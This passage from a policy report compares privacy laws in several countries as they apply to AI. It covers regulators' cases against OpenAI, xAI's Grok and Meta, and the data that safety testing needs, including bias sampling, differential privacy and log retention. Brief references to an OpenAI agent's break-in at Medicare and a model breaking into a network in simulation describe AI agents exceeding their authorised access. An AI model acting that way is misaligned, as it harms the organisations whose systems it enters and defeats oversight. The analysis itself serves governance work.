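| Impact assessment | Yearly, for "significant" organisations that the government names | Not in the statute | Not generally for companies | Not in the statute | For some exceptions to consent | Before high-risk processing |
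| Automated decisions | No specific right | No specific right | Disclosure in the privacy policy from 10 December 2026 | No specific right | No specific right | Information, human review and a chance to contest |
| Deletion | On request, with exceptions | When no longer needed | When no longer needed | On request in some cases | When no longer needed | On request in some cases |

Of the six, only British law gives a refused applicant the right to challenge the automated decision itself. Under the others, she must find a mistake in the data or a missing consent, and there may be neither. A bank could use accurate records with consent and still have an assistant that underrates everyone who recently moved to the country.

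Guidance fills part of the gap. In 2024, Singapore's regulator published non-binding guidelines on the use of personal data in AI systems that recommend or make decisions. Singapore's data protection law is one of the easier ones to train a model under because it has broad exceptions to consent, and the guidelines were partly meant to make companies confident about using those exceptions.

### Duties that have not started yet

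Australia's new transparency duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, two years after the amending act received assent. Companies will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions the programs make. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so the bank would have to disclose its assistant even though a loan officer signs off on the result.

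The applicant would learn from the policy that the bank uses such a program, but not why the program refused her. In 2023 the Australian government agreed that people should be able to ask for meaningful information about how significant automated decisions are made, but the 2024 act left that out. The government also agreed in principle to a right to erasure, a requirement that data use be "fair and reasonable" even where the person consented, and an end to the exemption for most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less. It left these for a second round of reform, so they will not apply until Parliament passes another act.

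India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act is three years old, but its main duties have not yet taken effect. The government notified the rules on 13 November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply, so the substantive provisions, including individual rights, adjudication and penalties, begin on 13 May 2027, according to *The practicalities of implementing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* (Singh, Inuganti and Sahay, 2026). The Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives the date as 14 May. Until then, a bank mainly has to follow older, more limited rules on protecting sensitive data.

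The only part of the scheme that began in November 2026 lets companies apply to become consent managers, which run services through which people give, review and withdraw consent (IANS, *Personal data protection*, 2026). Companies apply to the Data Protection Board (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026), but the Board has had nobody to receive their applications. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May. An official told Hindustan Times that the ministry had not finalised the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Courts had already begun sending litigants to the Board, according to Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (2026).

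Meanwhile, the government has kept refining the text. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an October order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. India's AI guidelines rely on the 2023 act, but as of early December 2026, an applicant a bank's assistant had wrongly rejected could not yet use her rights under it. This weakens the argument that India does not need an AI law because it has a privacy law.

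Canada is on its third attempt in six years to replace PIPEDA, its federal private-sector privacy law. Under Bill C-36, a bank would have to disclose its use of automated systems that "could have a legal or similarly significant effect" on people. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) notes that the failed 2022 bill used a broader test, "significant impact". A loan refusal would probably meet both tests, but a chatbot that gave a customer poor budgeting advice might have met only the 2022 test.

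The bill would change how the law is enforced more than what it requires. The federal privacy commissioner now acts largely as an ombudsman and cannot order a company to comply, according to *Third Time's the Charm* by the law firm Blakes. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission could issue binding orders, carry out audits, and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Criminal fines for the worst offences could reach C$25 million or 5 percent. People could sue for damages once the regulator or a court had established a violation.

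None of this is close to taking effect. The bill had its first reading on 15 June 2026 and had no recorded second-reading debate by July (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). In September its fate still depended on the autumn session (Rijo, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026). Bill C-36 cannot come into force without Bill C-34, the online safety bill that would create the commission. Setting up the commission could take up to 18 months after royal assent (BetaKit, *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*), and the current law and commissioner would stay in place until then.

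Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, expects a longer wait. Geist (2026) wrote that the government is updating the law for "2030 or later" because it chose to build a new regulator instead of giving the existing one more power. That date looks pessimistic if the 18-month estimate holds. But important parts of the bill depend on regulations that do not exist yet, and the two earlier bills died before anyone had to implement them.

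### The United States without a general privacy law

The United States has neither a general AI law nor a general federal privacy law. About twenty states have broad privacy laws, and federal law covers particular kinds of data, such as medical and financial records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it punish a company for breaking its privacy promises.

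A refused loan applicant may nevertheless be better off in the United States than in Australia. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Congress wrote that rule to fight discrimination in lending. A narrow law on lending decisions can therefore help the applicant more than a broad data protection law, though it would not help someone whom an AI system rejected for a gym membership.

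### Canada's investigation of OpenAI

On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators, one federal and three provincial, published findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that powered ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) accepts that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but the regulators objected to how OpenAI obtained and handled the data.

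More than 99 percent of the data OpenAI used for the first stage of training was collected automatically from the web. It included social media posts and discussion forums that contained information about children, health and political views. The regulators found this collection too broad. OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent by posting in public. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices replied that hardly anyone at the time would have expected a company to train a model on their posts. They also found that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent before training on their chats.

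Some of the findings resemble those of a safety assessment. OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as maths and history but had not measured their accuracy about individual people. One of its cofounders recalled that the company had worried about fabricated answers before the launch but went ahead after "limited evaluations", partly because other models were already out. The regulators treated this as a failure of accountability because OpenAI released the product first and then corrected systematic errors as they came up.

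OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made changes. It built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data, added evaluations of factual accuracy for GPT-5, and adopted data retention schedules. It also agreed to warn people using ChatGPT without an account that their chats may be used for training, and to send the regulators quarterly progress reports.

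The four offices reached different conclusions from the same facts. The federal office called the case "conditionally resolved". Quebec's regulator left consent and retention unresolved. British Columbia and Alberta, whose statutes are more specific, concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. By that reasoning, the models are unlawful in those two provinces whatever OpenAI does to improve them. Both commissioners can issue binding orders, but they joined the recommendations instead, perhaps because the alternative was to try to remove ChatGPT from both provinces.

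OpenAI had also retired both models before the findings came out, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so the investigation affected only the company's later practice.

### Canada's investigation of Grok

The case of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, moved much faster. In late December 2025 the social media platform X added a button that let users edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users soon found innocent-looking prompts that made it produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in eleven days. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, opened complaints against X Corp. and xAI on 15 January 2026 and published the results on 11 June.

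The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) rejects the companies' argument that their users had created the fake images of people and were responsible for them. Its reason is that the companies built, hosted and profited from the tool used to make the images. It also holds that a fake image of an identifiable person is that person's personal information. It therefore finds that the companies used sensitive data without consent, and that they broke a rule limiting organisations to purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

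The second ground let the commissioner examine the companies' safety work. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model but did not extend the assessment to the new one until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI had rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. The companies took more than ten days to introduce technical measures after they learned of the problem. X Corp. later reported that these measures had cut violations by about half, but did not give the original number.

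Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show their safeguards worked. They declined, but agreed to an annual independent audit, regular monitoring and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in new products. The complaint remained unresolved when the report came out, and Dufresne called for stronger powers, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

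### Brazil's order against Meta

Brazil's data protection authority could order a company to stop using personal data, a power Dufresne lacked. In June 2024 Meta began applying a policy that let it train generative AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. On 2 July the authority ordered it to stop using Brazilians' data for this purpose, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The authority objected to Meta's reliance on legitimate interests, its unclear notices, the obstacles to opting out, and the use of children's data without adequate protection.

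The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude data from accounts of people under 18. The order delayed the training by about two months. Meta could still use adults' posts unless they objected, which protects users much less than requiring their consent.

The difference from Canada is partly in the regulators' powers and partly in timing. Brazil's authority stepped in days after the policy took effect, when Meta could still change what went into the training data, while the Canadian regulators were dealing with models already in use. The power to issue a binding order would have helped Dufresne suspend an image tool, but it would not have given the OpenAI investigators a way to remove someone's forum posts from GPT-4.

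### Where privacy law stops

Privacy law's clearest limit is harm that involves no personal data. If the bank's assistant tells a customer that she can repay a loan early without a fee, and she then has to pay one, she has lost money because of an error about the bank's terms, not her personal data. Consumer law may help her. In the OpenAI case, the four Canadian offices noted easily foreseeable harms "beyond privacy" that lay outside their mandate.

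Dangerous capabilities are even further outside the scope of privacy law. PIPEDA does not require developers to test whether a model can break into a company network, as Kimi K3 did in simulation. A developer could train a model on licensed chemistry journals and computer code that contain hardly any names, and comply with every duty in the table, even if the model gave users serious help with a weapon. Privacy law would apply if someone used the model to steal customer records, but only after the harm had happened.

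Privacy law's coverage of public data varies more between countries because they define such data differently. In Canada, "publicly available" covers only a short list of sources set out in regulations, and the investigators noted that OpenAI could not have relied on it for data from so many kinds of website. India exempts data that people made public themselves. A developer may therefore use an Indian woman's own blog post about her debts, but not necessarily a neighbour's post about them, and a program that copies billions of pages cannot reliably determine who had the right to publish what. The exemption could be very broad or nearly useless, depending on how strictly the Board interprets it once it has members.

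Privacy law can apply to developers abroad. PIPEDA covers companies with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. In the Grok case, X's roughly 8.8 million daily users in Canada were good evidence of that connection, and neither company needed an office there. India's act applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in India, so it would not cover a developer that trained on Indians' data but offered nothing there.

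Collecting a penalty or enforcing an order abroad is harder. Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025, after the company told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The order could restrict the company's own app but could do little about copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models running elsewhere. If the bank ran such a model on its own servers, the developer would receive none of the customers' data, and the regulator could act only against the bank.

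Erasing personal data from a trained model is the most technical problem. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, and the model does not normally hold a person's record in one place where an engineer could erase it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "untraining" a model to remove one person's information was not currently feasible. Instead, the company blocks ChatGPT from displaying the person's details and filters them out of later training. It does this only when it can verify that the details belong to the person asking. Someone with a common name may learn only whether the name appears in the training data.

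A blocklist prevents much of the practical harm, since a lender cannot refuse someone a loan over a false claim that nobody sees. But it works only where the developer controls the model, which excludes open-weight models.

Regulators can instead take the drastic step of ordering a company to delete its model. In 2021, the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and kept pictures after people closed their accounts. The company had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, as well as data it should not have kept. This was proportionate for a small company's single-purpose software. Deleting a general-purpose model would shut down the bank's assistant and thousands of other products that had nothing to do with the violation. Such orders are therefore unlikely against the largest developers, who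 also collected the most data.

### Whether privacy regulators can be AI regulators

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has said that "current privacy laws apply to AI", while asking for updated ones. Past enforcement supports the claim that current laws apply. Privacy regulators got OpenAI to filter its training data, made Meta change its terms in Brazil, and found that xAI had launched an image tool after a poor risk assessment. No AI safety institute without legal powers has made similar formal findings against a developer. Privacy regulators also already have procedures for complaints and appeals, and they do not need a new statute for every new kind of product.

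Critics reply that a privacy regulator's mandate is too narrow, and they are right about the most severe risks. The regulator would have to stretch its statute badly to examine how well a model can break into computers. Courts might stop it, and it would have less time for the complaints that only it can handle. The objection is weaker for everyday harms, because loan refusals, leaks, false statements and deepfakes nearly always involve an identifiable person. The Canadian office also considers a fake image to be personal information, which extends its authority well beyond stored records.

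The regulator's technical capacity is a more practical worry. In the OpenAI case, the investigators tested whether ChatGPT warned users about errors, but they relied heavily on written submissions from the company's lawyers, interviews with its employees and its own evaluations. In the Grok case, they used the companies' submissions and public sources, and asked for a yearly independent audit. This approach is sensible for an office without a testing laboratory. But although the regulator could find xAI's evidence unconvincing, it could not easily measure for itself how often the safeguards failed.

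Canada's planned commission could make the staffing problem worse. Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, argues that the bill pushes aside an experienced privacy commissioner and gives the work to an overloaded body that will also police online safety. DLA Piper expects more direct enforcement because the same body could investigate and impose penalties. Both could be right if the commission starts slowly and then handles cases faster. Neither emphasises an advantage for AI oversight. Bill C-34 covers chatbot services as well as social media, so one regulator could examine both a chatbot's use of personal data and harmful answers that involve no personal data, whereas two separate bodies might each leave such a case to the other.

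The hardest objection to answer is that the legal test, consent, is a poor measure of whether a model is safe. Under British Columbia's and Alberta's reasoning, a carefully tested medical model would fail if its developer had scraped the web without permission, while a recklessly developed one trained on properly licensed data would pass. A regulator that applied this test strictly would spend much of its effort on models that pose little danger.

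PIPEDA's rule on appropriate purposes works better. It allows only purposes that a reasonable person would accept. In the Grok case, the commissioner applied it by comparing the harm with the benefit and asking whether the companies could have prevented the harm at a similar cost. A safety regulator would ask similar questions. India's statute has no equally broad test, and Australia has only proposed one. A government that wants its privacy regulator to deal with AI would gain more from such a rule than from stricter consent forms, provided the regulator can also order companies to act and can get qualified people to test their systems.

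## The data that testing and monitoring need, and the rules for using it

A test of whether a model can break into Chrome needs no personal data, because the test set consists of software flaws. Personal data is hard to avoid when a tester checks whether a hospital's system works as well for Cree patients as for everyone else, or when an investigator examines what a chatbot told someone who then came to harm. A safety body has to obtain people's records to do either, and privacy law applies to the safety body too.

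### What safety bodies need and who has it

| Data | Usual holder | Personal data? | Legal ground for obtaining it | Keeping and sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets | Institutes, universities, developers | Rarely, unless the questions use real records | The institute's own work, or a licence | No privacy deadline; share under secrecy terms |
| Records for checking bias | Hospitals, banks, benefits offices | Yes, often sensitive | Consent, a research exemption or a statute | Keep until the study ends; share results only |
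| User conversations | Developers and deployers | Nearly always | Users' consent, a research exemption or a legal order | Keep briefly; share extracts without identifying details |
| System logs | Developers, deployers, cloud companies | Often, through account names and network addresses | Security grounds, a legal duty or an order | Keep for a fixed period; share technical traces |
| Incident files | The affected organisation, regulators, developers | Often, including health details | A reporting duty or the person's consent | Keep while the case is open; publish summaries |

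A developer that voluntarily lets an institute test its model still needs a legal ground to hand over its users' conversations, and the institute needs one to receive them. In Canada, the institute would find a ground more easily, because the federal Privacy Act of 1983 lets government departments collect personal information that relates directly to their programs. The developer would still need its users' consent or an exception under PIPEDA, the private-sector law. India lets the state use personal data for functions that a law gives it, but no law gives the IndiaAI Safety Institute any functions, so the institute would probably have to rely on consent or the research exemption.

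An institute can sometimes avoid storing users' conversations. It could ask a developer how many users asked its chatbot about overdoses last month, and how often the answer included a crisis line. The developer would search its own records and send back two numbers. The institute would want to write the search itself or check a small sample of the results, so that it would not have to rely on trust in the developer's search.

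### Looking after a dataset

Even a test set with no personal data needs managing. A tester who receives a file of 5,000 medical questions needs to know its provenance, meaning where the data came from and what people have done to it since. The tester can treat reference answers written by nurses as a standard, but if another AI model wrote them, a high score may only show that the two models make the same mistakes.

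The *Curation policy* of PSDI, a British data service for the physical sciences, requires every dataset in its "AI Ready" collection to include a description in Croissant, a machine-readable format. The description covers each field, the data's provenance and how people annotated it. For safety tests, the annotation record should also show how often annotators disagreed, since human reviewers and judge models differed on up to two-fifths of the tasks in Singapore's agent exercise.

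Software can check some aspects of data quality, but not, for example, whether a hospital recorded the right diagnosis. AIDRIN, a tool that inspects datasets before they are used for AI, calculates how well a dataset represents different groups and how easily someone could identify the people in it. One of its measures is k-anonymity, which a dataset has if every person in it shares their identifying traits with at least k − 1 others.

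Coverage is harder to fix, because the missing data may not exist. Amitabh Nag, who runs BHASHINI, the Indian government's language AI programme, said in December 2026 that it had started with no data for the country's less-resourced languages. People took pictures into the field, described them aloud and translated the descriptions, according to IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). Goa's government is now collecting Konkani data. Describing pictures is a sensible way to gather data for a new language model, but a test set made from those descriptions would show little of how a Konkani speaker asks a doctor about chest pain. Testers would need to collect such questions separately.

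Test sets also have to stay secret, but testing can expose them. When an institute tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer's logs record every question, so even an unpublished set can reach the developer the first time it is used. The access agreement should forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and the institute should hold some questions back for later models. Some test makers also put a unique string of characters in their files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the test.

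Each copy of the data needs a named person who decides who may open it, and a date for deleting it or reviewing whether to keep it. Nobody can repeat a test after its questions have been deleted, whether or not privacy law requires the deletion.

### AIKosh, a platform for sharing

India's AIKosh is a government platform where organisations share datasets and AI models. It grew from 1,500 datasets at the end of August 2025 to more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. According to India's AI guidelines, developers need "evaluation datasets" that represent the country to check whether their systems are fair, and AIKosh is an obvious place to put them.

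Under AIKosh's *Terms of Use*, any registered user can download an "open" dataset. Anyone can find a "restricted" one, but downloading it requires the contributor's consent. Only the contributor can find or download a "private" one. None of these settings fits a secret test set perfectly, because open access would let developers train on it and private access would keep a second institute from repeating the test. Restricted access comes closest, provided the contributor checks who is asking and why. AIKosh may give contributors the names and email addresses of people who download their data, which would help trace a leak.

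AIKosh's quality control is less certain. The call for datasets in IndiaAI's *Addendum to EOI dated 25th March 2025* (2025) requires complete metadata, a licence and compliance with privacy law, and promises validation before publication. Yet under its terms, AIKosh "does not actively pre-screen Content" and gives no warranty of accuracy. Both could be true if the validation covers only paperwork and format. The platform also scores datasets for "AI readiness", according to Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform*, but IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025* found gaps in standardisation and documentation. A safety tester should check an AIKosh dataset before relying on it and keep a copy of the exact version used. If a contributor closes its account, AIKosh tries to delete the contributor's data within 90 days, although versions that other users have built into their own work remain.

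A more basic limit is that AIKosh accepts only non-personal and anonymised data. Removing enough detail to make patients unidentifiable often also removes their village, age or community, which a bias check needs. Anonymisation may also fail. In October 2026 the ministry that runs AIKosh warned in a draft framework, DEPA for AI Training, that "simple anonymization won't work" because people can be re-identified and the data loses its usefulness. The draft would keep raw records with the hospitals and banks that hold them, and let developers train models inside a secure environment under electronic contracts, as reported in Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

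### Taking the test to the records

OpenSAFELY, a service for analysing the records of general practices in England, works in a similar way. A researcher writes the code for an analysis using dummy data. The service runs the code on real records inside the data centres that already store them, so the researcher never sees a patient's file. Staff check the results before release and remove counts small enough to identify a patient. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of what it ran, so patients can find out what researchers did with their data.

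This design would suit testing a Toronto hospital's warning system on patients in Winnipeg. The Winnipeg hospital could run the system on its own past records and report how many deteriorating patients the system would have missed. Patient records also make a good secret test set, because a developer that has never seen them cannot have trained on them.

This approach works less well for a frontier model. The test needs the model and the records in one place, but a frontier developer is unlikely to put its weights in a hospital's data centre, and sending the records to the developer would remove the protection. The hospital can run an open-weight model itself. For other models, a government could pay for a secure facility that both sides trust, though one with enough computing power for a frontier model would be expensive.

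OpenSAFELY's practice of publishing code would also need some adjustment. Publishing the code is good for public trust, but a safety test's code may contain the test questions. The service could publish a description of the test immediately and the full code after the institute retires the test.

India's AI guidelines point out two limits of DEPA that also apply to testing. Privacy-protecting techniques can make a model perform worse, and controlling the training data does little to govern what the model does afterwards. A hospital using a model trained under a perfect DEPA contract could therefore still need to check the model's advice.

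### How many records a bias check needs

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a bank's AI assistant wrongly recommends refusing people from a small linguistic minority. The true error rate is 5 percent. With a random sample of n people from the group, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n).

With n = 400, this is about 2.1 percentage points, so the tester could place the rate between roughly 3 and 7 percent. If the group makes up 2 percent of the bank's records, the tester needs to draw about 400 / 0.02 = 20,000 records at random to include 400 of its members.

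The tester also has to know who belongs to the minority. Otherwise the 20,000 records show only an average error rate, in which the minority hardly counts. If the assistant made errors on 8 percent of the minority and 5 percent of everyone else, the overall rate would be 5.06 percent, and nobody would notice the gap. With the group labelled, the tester could measure the three-point gap with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, just small enough to distinguish it from chance.

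Knowing which group people belong to can reduce the amount of personal data a tester handles. If the bank has already recorded group membership, the tester can sample 400 people from the minority and a few thousand others for comparison, instead of 20,000 people. A rule against recording language or ethnicity may therefore lead a tester to collect more records and learn less from them.

Testers sometimes guess group membership from names or addresses. This is cheap and avoids asking anyone a sensitive question, but wrong guesses hide bias. If only half the people a program labels as minority members belong to the group, the error rate among them would be about 6.5 percent instead of 8. The apparent gap would fall to about 1.5 points, too small to detect with this sample.

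Rare outcomes further increase the number of records needed. To measure how often its system misses patients who later deteriorate, a hospital can use only the records of patients who did deteriorate. If one patient in ten deteriorates, a hospital needs about 200,000 records to find 400 such patients in a group that makes up 2 percent of records. Few hospitals have that many for one ward, so they would have to pool data, which involves more custodians and possibly more than one privacy law.

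### Exemptions for research and bias testing

Privacy laws often restrict data on ethnicity, religion and health more tightly than other data, because governments and employers have used it to persecute and exclude people. Testers need the same data to check whether an AI system is biased against particular groups. Legislatures have responded with exemptions, but many of these are of little use to outside testers.

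The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias and must not give any other party access to it. The ban on sharing protects people's privacy, but it also means that a safety institute or university cannot use the exemption to repeat a provider's check. In late 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exemption to more kinds of AI system.

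British law is more useful here. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether groups are treated equally, even if another company built the system. The organisation may not use the data to make decisions about particular people or in a way likely to cause them serious harm, and anyone can tell it in writing to stop using their data.

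India's exemption, which takes effect in May 2027, covers research and statistics generally. An organisation that meets the standards in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) does not have to follow the rest of the privacy act, including its consent rules. The standards require it to use only necessary data, make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, protect it and delete it when the work is done. The exemption will be convenient for testers but offers little reassurance to the people in the records, because the standards do not require approval from an ethics committee and the act has no special category for sensitive data. A tester could study caste on the same terms as shopping habits.

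The act also bars anyone relying on the exemption from using the data to make a decision about a specific person. A researcher who discovered that a bank had wrongly refused a woman could not use the research file to reopen her case, so the bank would have to find her in its own records. It is unclear whether "research" includes a company auditing its own product, and India's AI guidelines list the exemption's scope for AI development as an open question. The Data Protection Board, which has no members yet, could settle this once they are appointed.

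In Canada, PIPEDA allows scholarly research without consent if the researcher cannot do the work otherwise, getting consent is impracticable, and the organisation tells the privacy commissioner beforehand. A university would find this exemption easier to use than a commercial auditor would. Hospital records mostly fall under provincial health privacy laws, which have their own approval procedures, so a national test of a medical system could need a separate application in each province.

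An exemption is useless if nobody recorded the data. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask loan applicants about their race, but mortgage lenders must, so that regulators can look for discrimination. A tester could therefore check an AI assistant for racial bias in mortgage decisions fairly directly, but would have to guess applicants' race for car loans. The mortgage rule shows that a legislature can require lenders to collect data for monitoring while still forbidding discrimination in lending decisions.

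The case against collecting more sensitive data is that it could leak or be misused by a later government. A list of a bank's customers by religion, for example, could be dangerous whatever its original purpose. One answer is to have a separate custodian, such as a statistics office, hold the group labels. The bank would send the custodian its decisions with codes in place of customers' names, and the custodian would return only the error rate for each group, so the bank would never see the labels.

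### Publishing incident counts

Safety bodies also need to publish statistics without revealing who is in them. If a small town has one hospital and a regulator reports one chatbot incident involving a pregnant patient there, neighbours may know who she is. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of exposure. It requires a publisher to add random noise so that the published result would be almost as likely with or without any one person's data.

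Formally, let M be the procedure that produces the published result, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect people more. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including one person's data can make any result at most 65 percent more likely. Someone who reads a published result can therefore learn very little about whether that person was in the database.

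For a count in which each person appears at most once, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 2.8 at ε = 0.5, whatever the size of the count.

| True count | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range containing 95% of published results |
|---|---|---|
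| 4 incidents | 71% | −2 to 10 |
| 400 incidents | 0.7% | 394 to 406 |

The method works well for a national total of 400 incidents but badly for a count of four deaths linked to the same medical chatbot. If a regulator broke the total down across 100 hospitals, the noise would obscure most of the hospital figures too. A larger ε would reduce the noise but weaken privacy for the people in the small counts, who are also the easiest to identify.

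Repeated publication weakens the privacy guarantee. If the same person could appear in each of twelve monthly counts, and each count used ε = 0.5, the total ε for the year would be 6. The factor e^ε would then be about 400 instead of 1.65, leaving very little protection. The regulator would have to decide at the start of the year what ε to use for each release.

Safety bodies should use differential privacy for large totals and trends. For a small cluster, such as four deaths linked to a chatbot, trained investigators need the actual files under strict access controls, and the public needs a warning about the product. The warning can name the chatbot and the fault without naming a hospital or giving an exact count.

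### Logs that investigators need and users want deleted

Investigators need logs from before anyone knew there was a problem, but privacy law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. People may also want old conversations about private matters, such as their marriage, deleted.

India has largely settled this in favour of keeping data. From May 2027, an organisation must retain personal data, the associated traffic data and its processing logs for at least a year. In an example from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, a woman buys an e-book and then deletes her account, but the shop must still keep her order details and logs for a year. This duty was not in the draft rules, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, so the public could not comment on it in the consultation.

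The year of retained data will not necessarily help AI safety. The listed purposes for keeping it are national security, the state's functions under law, and deciding which companies should have extra privacy duties. Another rule requires a year of logs for investigating unauthorised access. Neither rule clearly covers a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose when there has been no unauthorised access. The hospital would still have the conversation, but an outside safety investigator might have no right to see it.

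The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This is shorter than the year India requires, but the EU rule's purpose is closer to AI safety because the logs are kept to trace how the system worked.

Courts can also override deletion. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI normally removed such chats within 30 days. Users who deleted chats therefore had much less control than they thought until that September, when the company's duty to keep new ones ended.

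Different kinds of log need different retention periods. A record of an AI agent's actions, including the time, model version and computers it contacted, can often leave out what the user wrote. In the Medicare break-in, the agent was OpenAI's own, so keeping its logs would not have meant keeping a customer's private conversation. Requiring action records to be kept for a year, about twice the 180 days in India's AI audit guidelines, would do little harm to privacy.

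The wrong-dose case is harder because the conversation itself is the evidence. A company could delete ordinary chats after 30 days and preserve a conversation as soon as someone reports a problem with it. But it would lose the evidence for problems discovered later, such as a benefit refusal that the applicant learns was wrong only after six months. Legislators could reasonably require longer retention for AI systems used in medicine, lending and benefits, where organisations already keep files on their decisions, and allow much shorter periods for casual chat.

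### Sending evidence across borders

An AI model that a British institute has tested may run on a server in Virginia and fail in Delhi. Investigators in the three countries would want to compare records, but data localisation and transfer rules may prevent this.

India's 2025 rules generally allow organisations to send personal data abroad, with two relevant exceptions. The government can specify personal data that "significant" organisations must keep in the country, along with the traffic data showing where that data went. It can also set conditions on making data available to a foreign state or any body that state controls. A foreign AI safety institute is usually part of a government, so these conditions could make it harder for an Indian hospital to send an incident file to Britain's institute than to a private laboratory in London. Much of the effect depends on orders the government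 may issue under the rules.

Other transfer rules also treat public bodies differently from companies. The EU has decided that Canada protects personal data well enough for free transfers, but only to organisations subject to PIPEDA. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is not covered because it is part of a federal department, so a European public body would need another legal basis to send it identifiable records. Partnerships between institutes, such as the one Canada and Britain renewed in October 2026, will probably need terms for such transfers if their joint work moves from testing models to investigating harm.

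There is a serious argument for localisation, because data held abroad is subject to foreign courts and intelligence agencies, and a local regulator may struggle to get it back. The Medicare case gives this argument some support, since Australia's first information about what the agent had read came from an American company. But an Australian localisation law would not have helped, because the missing evidence was OpenAI's log of its own agent. Requiring the developer to preserve its logs and hand over relevant extracts would have been more useful.

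Testers can avoid many transfers by exchanging methods and results instead of records. Each country runs the same test on its own data and sends the others its error rates, sample sizes and a description of any faults. Countries can often share technical details of an attack, such as the malicious code and the model version, without including anyone's name. But a foreign partner cannot examine the underlying records if a result looks wrong. Partners could agree in advance to let a visiting investigator inspect the records inside the country that holds them.

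Even if the law allowed countries to share incident files, many would have nobody to send them to. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information. They found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were clear gaps in exchanging information on risks across borders.

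### When safety monitoring becomes surveillance

A system that records what people ask chatbots, keeps the records for a year and lets the government search them would be useful for AI safety. But a government could also use it to find out who was asking about abortion, strikes or an opposition party. This concern is reasonable given the misuse of the face-recognition system in Buenos Aires.

India's national guidelines promise confidentiality to organisations that report to the proposed AI incident database. They also say that the database must expand to include classified threat intelligence, and that police may work with the AI Safety Institute on how to use the reports. These aims conflict, because a hospital might readily describe a chatbot's mistake to safety researchers but would hesitate if police could read the patient's conversation.

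From May 2027, the data protection rules will let authorised officials require any organisation that handles personal data to provide information for national security or for functions under other laws. If disclosure could harm security, officials will be able to forbid the organisation to tell the person concerned. The act also lets the government exempt chosen state bodies from its requirements for reasons of security or public order (EY, 2025). The AI Safety Institute may get little from these powers because it has no statutory functions. The powers mainly help security agencies, which could use them to obtain records a company kept for safety reasons.

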